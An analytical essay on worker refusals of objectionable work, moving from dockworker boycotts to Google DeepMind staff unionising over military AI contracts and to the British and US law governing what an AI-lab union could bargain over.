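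A limited aim makes a refusal easier to sustain. The San Francisco dockworkers left only the South African goods in the hold, so the shipping line still got most of its cargo. The dockworkers at Fos likewise still handled the civilian containers. At East Kilbride, the Chilean engine contract was a tiny part of the factory's business, which helps explain why managers tolerated the boycott. But a refusal that costs an employer little usually puts little pressure on anyone else, unless the goods are as hard to replace as those engines were.

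To refuse work on ethical grounds, workers also have to know what they are handling. The Fos dockworkers learned about the machine-gun links from journalists. When the Swedish union tried to map military cargo, the employers told the court that the mapping was a security threat and possibly a crime. An employer that keeps secret who its customers are and how they use its products can prevent a refusal without having to argue about the ethics.

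### Should workers make foreign policy?

The democratic objection to unions that block rearmament also applies to dockworkers, because voters can't remove dockworkers either. The power to refuse cargo can also serve any cause. East Coast dockworkers used it against the Soviet Union in 1980. In March 2022, workers at Pisa airport in Italy refused to load weapons for Ukraine that, according to their union, had been labelled humanitarian aid. People who admire the San Francisco dockworkers may feel differently about the workers in Pisa, though both groups acted on conscience against their government's policy.

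Harry Bridges, who led the ILWU for four decades, accepted the charge of interfering in foreign policy and said doing so was the union's right and duty, according to FoundSF's *Bay Area Longshore Workers Fought Against Apartheid*. Other workers who refuse make a more personal argument. "When you're a dock worker, it's very hard to look the other way," Helgeson told Smythe (2025), in *Swedish Dockworker Fired Over Blockade of Israeli Weapons*. On this view, workers are declining to help carry out policy, not setting it. The Arbetet article adds that Sweden had a duty under the Genocide Convention to act over Gaza, and that the dockworkers stepped in because the government did not. Others dispute that reading of the law, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

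The personal argument works well for Fulton, who would not repair an engine himself. It's less convincing when a union controls all the labour at a port, because its members' refusal can stop the goods altogether. Limiting the delay to a few days is a reasonable compromise. It lets dockworkers avoid handling the cargo themselves and makes the government defend the shipment in public, but leaves the final decision with people voters can remove.

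## What AI-lab workers have demanded so far

Google employees had no union when they won their first dispute with the company over military AI. In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018 several thousand employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract expire in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

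The protest did not stop Maven, which the US has reportedly used to choose targets in its war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly. The principles left Google free to do other military work. In 2021, while they were in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google fired 28 employees who protested against the contract in 2024, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

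In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and another executive wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims including national security.

### From the Pentagon agreement to the ballot application

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to The Information's reporting, described in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the government may not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto the government's decisions.

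More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court. Google's managers could therefore see what might happen if they refused too.

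DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had voted that month, when reports suggested that a deal was close, and 98% of voters backed a request for recognition. On 5 May the CWU and Unite, which also represents weapons workers, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff in London. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". Google had a point, because only union members had voted, so their vote is weak evidence of what the rest of the office wanted.

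Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU welcomed the offer and expected a ballot within months. Reuters noted that the talks delayed any legal process that could force recognition. The first meeting failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee.

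On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote soon, but a vote before January was likely only if Google and the unions agreed quickly on the bargaining unit. The committee had ten working days, until 26 November, to decide whether to accept the application. The two sides then had up to 20 working days, until Christmas Eve, to agree on the unit. If they failed, the committee had another ten to decide it for them, and it could extend any of these periods.

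The size of the unit is also uncertain. The CWU says it has over 1,000 workers, while Steinhorn says 1,200. Google must give its own count for each type of worker within five working days after the committee accepts the application, which should resolve the difference.

### The five demands

The staff want:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
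- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds
- assurances on automation.

The first demand would cost Google the most revenue, since it would have to give up customers. The second may achieve less than its supporters hope. Engadget describes it as a commitment not to develop technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". Gemini is a general-purpose model that can summarise a report or analyse drone footage, so Google could argue that injury is not its primary purpose. Google signed Nimbus under the old pledge, so restoring the same wording probably wouldn't end that contract.

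A right to refuse would also be harder to use at DeepMind than in a newsroom. According to Steinhorn, the organisers have in mind technology that lets armed forces automate killing, or that governments could use for surveillance or to kill civilians indiscriminately. An engineer could refuse to adapt Gemini for an army, but one who makes it better at reading images for everyone also improves it for the army, and may never work on anything the company calls a military project. The clause would have to define which work engineers could refuse.

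Automation did not appear in the lists of demands published in May, but employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that AI can replace researchers too. This is the demand closest to ordinary bargaining over job security, and it may attract colleagues who don't object to military contracts.

Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that the company's leaders had repeatedly said Israel used its work only for administration. The employee argued that even administrative use would make what they called a genocide cheaper and more efficient. Israel strongly denies that it is committing genocide. Outsiders can't easily check either side's account, but an ethics body with access to the contracts might be able to.

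### What British law would make Google discuss

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to negotiate over most of these demands. Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, which governs recognition that an employer has not accepted voluntarily, defines collective bargaining as negotiations over "pay, hours and holidays", unless the parties agree on other subjects. Employees say DeepMind's managers now rely on this limit.

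The two sides could agree to discuss more subjects, before or after the committee orders recognition. But if they can't agree on how to bargain, the committee imposes a procedure, which the Act limits to the three basic subjects even if the parties have accepted others.

Voluntary recognition can cover much more. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists the allocation of work, discipline and dismissal among the subjects of a collective agreement. A right to refuse a project fits that list well, because it concerns which tasks staff must do and whether the company can punish them for declining. Assurances against layoffs would also fit. A ban on military customers would fall outside the list, but Google could still agree to one.

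The unions can also put pressure on Google without recognition, since a British union doesn't need it to call a strike. The union must first ballot the members concerned, and there must be a trade dispute, which the law defines by a similar list of employment subjects. If a strike is mainly about something else, the employer can sue the union and ask a court to stop the strike.

In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to keep the FA Cup final off the satellite link to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new contract term.

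The DeepMind staff are asking for a right to refuse, which is close to Denning's clause. A strike for that right would therefore have a better chance in court than a strike to end the contracts with Israel and the Pentagon. Google could still argue that the refusal clause was a pretext, citing the first item on the staff's list of demands.

British collective agreements are rarely enforceable in court, so if Google broke one, the union's last resort would usually be industrial action. Employees could still sue over a right to refuse if it was part of their own employment contracts. Lewis Silkin considers no-strike clauses of little practical value to British employers, so the union would be freer to strike during an agreement than an American one.

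### How many votes the unions need

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition. Since 6 April 2026, unions no longer have to show in advance that most of the workers are likely to support them, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). To apply, a union needs only 10% of the bargaining unit as members, which is 120 people in a unit of 1,200, and the government may lower that percentage.

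The unions now need only a majority of the votes cast in the ballot. Before April, as the TUC explains, at least 40% of the whole unit also had to vote yes, or 480 people in a unit of 1,200.

| Turnout | Votes cast | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 181 | 480, so the unions could not win |
| 50% | 600 | 301 | 480 |
| 70% | 840 | 421 | 480 |
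| 93% | 1,116 | 559 | 559 |

The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. At 50% turnout, the unions could win with the support of a quarter of the staff, whereas the old rule would have required 40%. Once turnout passes 80%, as it did in Rockstar's ballot, the new rule makes no difference.

A narrow win on a low turnout would give the unions legal recognition but little power to get anything beyond the three compulsory subjects. Google would know that most of its staff hadn't voted for the union and might not strike. Losing would be worse, because a union generally can't apply again for the same unit for three years.

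Unions can also win recognition without a vote. If most of the unit are already members, the committee must normally order recognition at once, though it can still hold a ballot if it thinks that would be better for industrial relations. The unions asked for a ballot, which suggests they don't have 601 members in a unit of 1,200.

The 2025 Act also gave unions a right to seek access to workplaces, in person and online, from 30 October 2026. Three days later, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would give access to Prospect, another union with members in defence. A Google spokesperson told ITPro that the company had made the agreement to comply with the new law (*Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, the agreement covers about 7,000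 UK employees but not DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected. Access lets a union recruit but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with it.

### Letters and resignations

AI workers have mostly protested without a union. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Both companies later made agreements with the Pentagon. Another staff letter that year, "Pacing the Frontier", concerned the speed of AI development.

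These letters let employees of rival institutions act together, as the physicists' pledge against Star Wars had. But Google had less reason to give way than in 2018, when Maven was one small contract and the company lost little by refusing it. By 2026, most of its main competitors were willing to supply the Pentagon. A DeepMind developer told The National that the company had ignored petitions signed by hundreds of staff, and that staff who asked questions at meetings got "non-answers" written by the communications team.

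Sofia Liguori tried several kinds of protest before she resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for electricity grids, which had no obvious military use. HR NEWS reports that she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, she began a "personal sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She later concluded that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

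Liguori's departure led to one concession. She published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from criticising DeepMind for the rest of their lives, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change that clause for existing staff. The change would help employees who want to speak publicly, but it would not affect the military contracts.

### The threat of a research strike

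The unionising staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would keep working but avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Under British law this is industrial action short of a strike, so the union would have to hold a ballot before organising it. Google could refuse to accept partial work and withhold pay.

DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, as the engine workers at East Kilbride were. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing staff and hasn't laid anyone off for years. Liguori argues that systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the labs can't risk strikes.

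That may be true of the people who keep the service running, but a research strike would mainly delay the next model, and the Pentagon could keep using the current one. Google also has AI researchers in the US who could take over some of the work. The strike would probably hurt Google most if it lasted for months while competitors released better models, so it would threaten Google's commercial position more than it would threaten any military operation.

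### OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's staff hope to be the first at a frontier AI lab to win union recognition, and there is much less sign of organising at OpenAI or Anthropic. One DeepMind employee, giving a second-hand impression of a competitor, told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were becoming more open to unionising, partly because they feared changes in corporate governance that would concentrate power. The same employee thought that American researchers worried more about AI as a danger to humanity than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement.

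Security guards employed by contractors at OpenAI and Anthropic have voted to strike. Their dispute is with the contractors, and it does not give the labs' own researchers a union or a say in how anyone uses the models.

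## Which AI-lab demands US law would let a union press

American AI researchers would have to build a union almost from nothing. Unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Suppose that 1,000 researchers and engineers at an imaginary lab in San Francisco have voted for a union and the NLRB has certified it. The lab trains general-purpose AI models, sells them to businesses and the Pentagon, and tells recruits that it puts safety first.

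The union could propose anything lawful, but could hold out and strike only over mandatory subjects. Neither the NLRB nor any court appears to have ruled on any of the demands below at an AI lab. The likely class given for each demand is a prediction based on cases about newspapers, hospitals, cleaners and builders.

| Demand | Likely class, and why | The lab's best answer | Wording that would help the union |
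|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse an assignment | Mandatory, because it concerns assignments and discipline | Work on a general model serves every customer | No discipline for declining a listed project, and a transfer to other work |
| Protection for reporting safety problems | Mandatory, because staff could lose their jobs for reporting | Reports may expose trade secrets | A list of people who may receive reports made in good faith |
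| Staff and time for safety testing | Mandatory as workload, permissive if it fixes the release date | Release dates are product decisions | A limit on hours and on tests per person |
| Limits on non-disparagement terms | Mandatory for current staff, because the terms affect pay and discipline | The lab must protect its reputation and secrets | No loss of pay or shares for lawful statements about safety or working conditions |
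| Notice and severance when AI replaces staff | Mandatory as effects bargaining; the decision to automate is uncertain | Automation changes the product as well as the payroll | A fixed notice period and a set number of weeks' pay |
| Outside ethics body | Permissive if it reviews products, probably mandatory if it settles grievances | Outsiders would see secrets and control products | Power only over disputes about refusals and reports |
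| Veto on releases, or a pause in training | Permissive, because it controls the product | Management decides what to make and when | Notice of large training runs, and a tester's right not to sign a report |
| Ban on military customers | Permissive and possibly illegal, because it controls whom the lab deals with | The clause is a hot-cargo agreement | A right for members to decline military work, with no customer named |

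### Refusing an assignment

Among the demands that mainly protect outsiders, the right to refuse work has the strongest legal case. It determines what work the lab can assign and whether it can punish employees who refuse. In *First National Maintenance*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed "work rules" among the subjects that are almost entirely about employment.

Wachspress, in *Can Workers Bargain Over Bombs?*, made a different argument, on behalf of car workers whose union had called for a ceasefire in Gaza. She relied on moral injury, the distress of having to take part in an act one finds morally repugnant. If a factory switches from trucks to tanks, she argued, the decision directly affects the workers who have to build the tanks. The union could then ask to bargain over how the company assigns that work and who may opt out. Wachspress accepted that no precedent supports a right to bargain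 over customers or products, but she thought a clause protecting individuals had a better chance than one that made the employer give up a customer.

She pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who resigned rather than make tank turrets. That decision is of limited help because it restricted the state, not employers, and rested on religious freedom, which most objecting engineers would not claim. A union might do better to leave out moral injury and argue only that its members could be fired for refusing.

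The lab would object, as DeepMind could in London, that an engineer who improves a general model improves it for every customer. The union could limit the clause to projects that have their own staff, such as adapting a model for a particular weapons system, and promise two weeks' notice before a member leaves such a project.

Such a clause would also help the union learn what the lab is doing. An employer must give a union the information it needs to judge a grievance, so if the lab disciplined an engineer for refusing a project, the union could ask what the project was for. US tech workers have already sought this kind of information. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* calls on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and to tell workers about their contracts with immigration agencies.

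### Reporting problems and speaking in public

Without a contract, an employee who warns that a product is bad for its users may have no protection under the NLRA. *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work* (Crain 2024) describes a dance instructor in New Mexico whose employer punished her for complaining at a staff meeting that a program for poor families didn't suit the Hispanic community it served. The NLRB called her action "admirable" but ruled against her in 2016, partly because it regarded the performance as the employer's product, not a working condition. A tester who tells colleagues that a model gives dangerous advice to teenagers could lose for the same reason.

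A contract can protect employees from being disciplined for reporting dangers, because discipline is a mandatory subject of bargaining whatever the employee was talking about. A California law in force since January 2026 already protects some lab staff who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage those risks. The union could ask for the same protection for everyone in the unit and for reports of less extreme dangers. It would more easily win protection for reports to managers, the board of directors and regulators than for leaks to journalists, which the lab would say give away trade secrets.

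Non-disparagement terms, which forbid staff to criticise the company, affect pay as well as speech. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned. Shares are part of compensation, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1956 that an employer had to bargain over a stock purchase plan. A rule against criticism is also a work rule. The D.C. Circuit noted that one of the office rules the Pottstown Mercury had to withdraw required staff to behave outside working hours so "as not to reflect adversely on the newspaper".

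The union would need to negotiate over silence agreements before its members left. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that retired workers are no longer employees in the bargaining unit, so the lab could probably refuse to discuss agreements that former staff have already signed. In 2023 the NLRB ruled that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering laid-off workers severance pay in return for broad promises of silence. The Board's present majority may not keep that rule, so the union has good reason to put a limit on such promises in its contract.

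### Time for safety testing

Nurses made patient safety a bargaining subject by asking for fewer patients per nurse, and safety testers could make a similar argument about models. Suppose a lab has ten testers and tests that take 2,400 hours of work. At 40 hours a week each, the testers need six weeks. If managers want to release the model in three, each tester must work 80 hours a week or the lab must skip some tests.

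A contract that capped the week at 45 hours would allow 1,350 hours of testing in three weeks, a little over half of what the tests require. The lab would need eight more testers to finish on time. It could instead postpone the release, but the union would not have demanded that, so the lab would find it hard to argue that the clause controls its product. The lab could raise that objection much more easily against a demand for "at least six weeks of testing before any release", although the same ten people would take the same time to finish the tests under either clause.

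Under an hours limit, the lab could keep its release date by cutting tests. To discourage this, the union could borrow from newsroom contracts and ask that no tester have to sign a safety report she believes is false or incomplete. The lab could still release the model, as an editor can run a story without a byline, but it would have to publish the report without the testers' names, and customers or regulators might ask why.

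### Automation and severance

If the lab replaced some of its engineers with AI, it would have to bargain over the effects on them, including severance pay. Las Vegas hotel workers have negotiated extra severance for layoffs caused by technology. The lab might also have to bargain over the decision itself, but the law is unsettled. In 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over decisions to automate.

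Since then the employer's motive has mattered most. In *Otis Elevator* (1984), the NLRB asked whether a decision was based on labor costs or on a change in the nature or direction of the business. The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in a 2003 case about a cinema chain that had laid off its film projectionists. The chain said new technology had made them unnecessary, but it had installed that technology years earlier. The court concluded that the chain was cutting labor costs and should have bargained.

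The lab would have a better defence than the cinema chain, because it also wants to develop and sell automated research. It could argue that replacing each engineer improves the product. The union would answer that a model writing the same code as its members is like the cheaper contractor in the 1964 *Fibreboard* case. The union would need evidence of the lab's motive, most of which would be in the lab's planning documents. A negotiated notice period would at least let the union request those documents before the layoffs.

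### An ethics body with limited powers

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care company, negotiated with its unions over who should oversee AI. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that managers doubted whether a single committee could control every AI decision, because some matters had to stay confidential and people choose technology in many parts of the company. The two sides agreed to a national task force with five members from labor and five from management. It will bring in experts and discuss planned AI systems that affect several regions.

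A frontier lab would object even more strongly to sharing its plans, because rivals could profit from knowing what it intends to train. It could also refuse to bargain over a product review body, since that is probably a permissive subject. The union could instead ask for an outside panel to decide disputes over refused assignments and safety reports. Such a panel would work like an arbitrator, and grievance procedures are a mandatory subject. The panel could not stop a release, but over time its decisions would show which projects staff refused and which warnings managers ignored.

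### Releases, training runs and the lab's mission

A veto on releases or a pause in training would give the union control over the lab's product, and employers don't have to bargain over that. Evidence that the next model was dangerous probably wouldn't change this, because risks to the public aren't part of the Supreme Court's test.

Scholars who sympathise with tech workers read the law the same way. In *Organizing for Morality in High Tech, Part One*, Silbermann doubts that the NLRA protects workers who protest against their employer's choice of customers, or requires the employer to bargain over that choice, because such disputes do not concern workers' material interests. She gives the example of nine Google engineers who refused in 2018 to build a security feature that the company needed to win military contracts.

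Google's later dispute with its staff shows that the outcome can depend on whether workers are also organising. Employees discovered that they had unknowingly been working on a censored search engine for China, and Google dropped the project. They then asked it to refuse work for US immigration agencies. In November 2019 Google fired four of the protesters, saying they had broken its data security rules. The NLRB's General Counsel took up the case because the firings looked like retaliation for union organising, and Google settled in 2022. Crain thinks Google would "undoubtedly" have won if the workers had been protesting only about its customers.

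Crain wants the NLRB to treat a company's ethical promises as part of what it pays its employees. Some firms use a mission to attract people who might earn more elsewhere, so in her view employees who protest when the firm abandons that mission are defending their own interests. The theory fits the imaginary lab well, because the lab recruits people by promising to put safety first. But Crain's proposal would mainly protect protesters from being fired. It would not clearly oblige the lab to bargain over a pause, and a lab could get around the proposal by making vaguer promises.

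Silbermann's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech, Part Two* suggests that labor law should provide a process for bargaining without deciding in advance what the parties may bargain over. This would help employers too. Under such a rule, the company in Wooster could have held up a contract until the union accepted a ballot on the company's last offer. Her *Organizing for Morality in High Tech, Part Three* compares private employees with public ones, whose speech on matters of public concern has some constitutional protection. That comparison supports letting engineers criticise a weapons contract more strongly than it supports giving them a right to bargain over it.

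### Could the lab lawfully agree to refuse the Pentagon?

Even if the lab agreed to a clause against supplying the Pentagon, the clause could be void as a hot-cargo agreement. Section 8(e) of the NLRA covers agreements to stop "doing business with any other person". The Act's definition of a person lists individuals, partnerships and corporations, but not governments.

The nearest Supreme Court case arose in Wisconsin, where Door County had hired several contractors to build an addition to its courthouse. Only the plumbing contractor used non-union labor. The plumbers' union sent one man to picket the building, and all work stopped because the other contractors' union members would not cross his picket line. Wisconsin's courts ordered the union to stop picketing. They thought the NLRB had no authority in a dispute involving a county, because the Act says that a county is not an "employer".

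The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Plumbers' Union v. Door County* (1959). The Act also excludes railroads from the term "employer", but the Court had already decided that a railroad was still a "person" who could ask the NLRB for protection against a secondary boycott, and it saw no reason to treat a county differently. A federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in *NLRB v. Local Union, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, a case about an electricians' picket.

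The Pentagon is probably a "person" too, because the sentence that excludes counties from the term "employer" also excludes the United States. But the case wasn't about a federal agency, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the plumbers had broken the law. Congress added Section 8(e) four months after the decision, using much the same words.

Naming a customer makes the clause illegal only if the union also has a secondary aim. In the 1967 case about Philadelphia carpenters, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the agreement was "addressed to the labor relations of the contracting employer" and its own employees. The Court allowed the carpenters to refuse to hang factory-fitted doors because they wanted to keep the fitting work. The union's aim is secondary if the union is trying to affect the other business, or to benefit people other than the employer's own employees, even if it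 has no dispute with that business.

A ban on work for the Pentagon looks secondary by that test, because its purpose is to change what happens on a battlefield. It would not improve anyone's hours or keep any work in the bargaining unit. A political motive would not change that result, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in a case about dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo.

The union could reasonably reply that Congress passed Section 8(e) to protect neutral companies from other people's labor disputes, and that a lab that builds a targeting system isn't neutral, because the union is objecting to what its own employer makes. No court has ruled on this argument for an AI company. A promise not to build weapons for anyone would be safer than one that named the Pentagon, because it would limit the lab's products without singling out another "person", though the lab could still refuse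 to discuss it.

The clause's wording matters even if the lab agrees to it, because anyone can file a charge with the NLRB. A defence contractor that used the lab's models could challenge the clause, and the union might lose it. An individual right to decline military work avoids most of this risk because it concerns only the lab and its own employees.

### How many researchers could join the unit

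The lab would probably try to keep senior researchers out of the bargaining unit. Suppose the 1,000 researchers and engineers work in teams of eight, each with a leader. If the leaders use their own judgment to decide who does which task, the NLRB might count all 125 as supervisors. If another 75 senior researchers sit on committees whose advice on releases the lab normally follows, the lab could call them managers. Excluding both groups would remove a fifth of the staff from the unit, including many who know most about the risks.

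These numbers are invented, and the true share could be much lower, because many project leaders still count as employees. Directing a hundred AI agents doesn't make someone a supervisor, because the Act refers to authority over "other employees". Access to business secrets doesn't exclude anyone either. The NLRB excludes "confidential" employees, but by that it means people such as the assistants of executives who set labor policy.

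Losing the senior fifth would weaken a strike as well as the union's expertise. Supervisors and managers could keep the most important work going.

### What classified work would change

Secret work makes several of the demands harder to enforce, but it does not prevent collective bargaining. Workers at the nuclear plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had made uranium for the first atomic bomb, voted on union representation in 1946.

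Contractors may share classified information only with people who have a clearance and need to know it. An engineer who objected to a classified project might therefore be unable to tell her union representative why, and an arbitrator without a clearance couldn't hear the evidence. The union's right to information would also be weaker. The U.S. Supreme Court has recognised the danger of accidental leaks by unions even for ordinary business secrets. The union could ask the lab to pay for one representative and a few arbitrators to seek clearances, though the government would decide whether to grant them.

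An employee who lost her clearance could not expect an arbitrator to restore it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board that reviewed dismissals of federal employees could not review the decision to deny a clearance. The union can, however, negotiate a transfer to unclassified work at the same pay. It could also ask that nobody be required to apply for a clearance. This may be the most practical form of conscience clause for military work, because the employee refuses before learning any secrets and doesn't have to give a reason.

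The contract could not authorise staff to reveal classified information, so reports of danger would have to go through channels the government permits. Military work would also expose the union to a 1947 law that lets the president ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and threatens national health or safety. The Supreme Court upheld such an order against the 1959 steel strike because of its effects on defence projects. A strike at one lab might not affect enough of the industry, but one at several labs could.

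### The same slowdown at several labs

A single lab has good reason to resist delay because its competitors would overtake it. A union with members at three rival labs might therefore want all of them to postpone their next models by six months. If the labs agreed to this among themselves, they would risk an antitrust suit, because competitors generally may not agree to hold back products. The labs might hope that a union contract would protect them.

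Antitrust law exempts much of what unions do. A union that acts alone in its members' interests, for instance by striking, is generally exempt by statute. Courts have added a narrower exemption for agreements between unions and employers, since collective bargaining could hardly work if every agreed wage counted as illegal price-fixing. A union can lose its protection by joining businesses in a scheme to control a market. In the carpenters' case, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled a 1945 case in which New York electricians had done this. Local contractors had promised to buy only from local manufacturers, who in return sold only to contractors that employed the union's members.

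Two 1965 decisions set the main limits on unions' exemption from antitrust law. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of conspiring to drive small competitors out by imposing wages they couldn't afford. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a union may seek the same wages from every employer if it does so for its own reasons, but loses the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those wages on others.

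The other case, *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea*, concerned a contract that stopped Chicago food stores from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m. Jewel, a supermarket chain, wanted to sell packaged meat later without a butcher present. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit because it was closely tied to the butchers' own working hours. The Court reasoned that the duty to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions "weighs heavily in favor of antitrust exemption". It would be unfair to make an employer bargain over a subject and then punish it for reaching an agreement. The exemption is therefore safest for mandatory subjects.

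In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers and Steamfitters Local 100* (1975), the Court ruled 5–4 against a union that had picketed a Texas builder. The union neither represented nor sought to represent the builder's employees. It wanted the builder to give plumbing and similar work only to firms that had contracts with the union. The Court refused an antitrust exemption because the agreement shut competing firms out of the market, whatever their wages or working conditions.

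A 45-hour weekly limit for safety testers at all three labs would resemble the butchers' hours, even if it delayed some releases. A six-month ban on new models would probably fall outside the exemption, because it would restrict what customers can buy and have little to do with anyone's working day.

The union would also have to be careful about how it got the labs to agree. A lab that accepted a costly limit would want a promise that its rivals would have to accept the same one, but *Pennington* forbids that promise. The union could instead decide on its own to seek the same terms from every lab and approach each one separately. Or the labs could agree to bargain with it as a group, as employers in some other industries do. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply when football clubs bargained together with the players' union, reached an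 impasse and then jointly imposed a fixed wage on reserve players. But that dispute was about pay, so it gives little assurance to labs that want to agree on release dates.

Without the exemption, the labs could not defend an agreement to slow down just by arguing that a slower race would be safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that judges may not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Anyone whose business suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, so a customer that had to wait six months for a better model might have a claim against both the labs and the union.

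## Whether AI-lab unions should bargain over safety and military use

People disagree over whether an AI-lab union should press demands about safety and military use, even where the law would let it. Safety demands concern the risk that a model helps somebody cause a disaster or acts outside its developers' control. Military use can do harm even if the model works exactly as its developers intended.

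Concerns about AI safety and military use often come from different people. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, with a wave of researchers who had quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity. According to HR NEWS, Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Anthropic also treated the two issues separately. In one week of February 2026, it dropped a safety pledge but refused to drop its two limits on military use, which Scientific American describes as no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.

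### Promises that companies can withdraw

Union supporters argue that a lab can abandon its own policies whenever they become inconvenient, while a contract binds it for a fixed term. Their best recent example is Anthropic's 2023 promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise.

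Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

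If the pledge had been in a union contract, Anthropic would have needed the union's consent to drop it early. But if the company was right that pausing alone makes the world less safe, the contract would have held it to a harmful promise. Whether it was right depends on how quickly rivals would move ahead and how much Anthropic's own safety work matters. Because this is uncertain, a union could instead ask for notice and published reasons before any change, which would give staff time to object without forcing a pause.

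Written terms also need somebody willing to enforce them. Journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use the lab's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI it built. The board met once. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. A union's members could likewise accept higher pay instead of enforcing the terms they had won.

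Public pressure over military use has sometimes got results without a union. In late February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons were among the company's "main red lines", according to Futurism's *Thems The Brakes*. OpenAI then signed a deal allowing the Pentagon all lawful uses. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reported that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google's later deal attracted less attention, though a lawyer who compared the two deals thought Google's gave the Pentagon more freedom.

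### What staff can see

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. This argument is strong on safety, because a tester may know weeks before release that a model has failed a test, while outsiders may never learn of it unless the company publishes the result.

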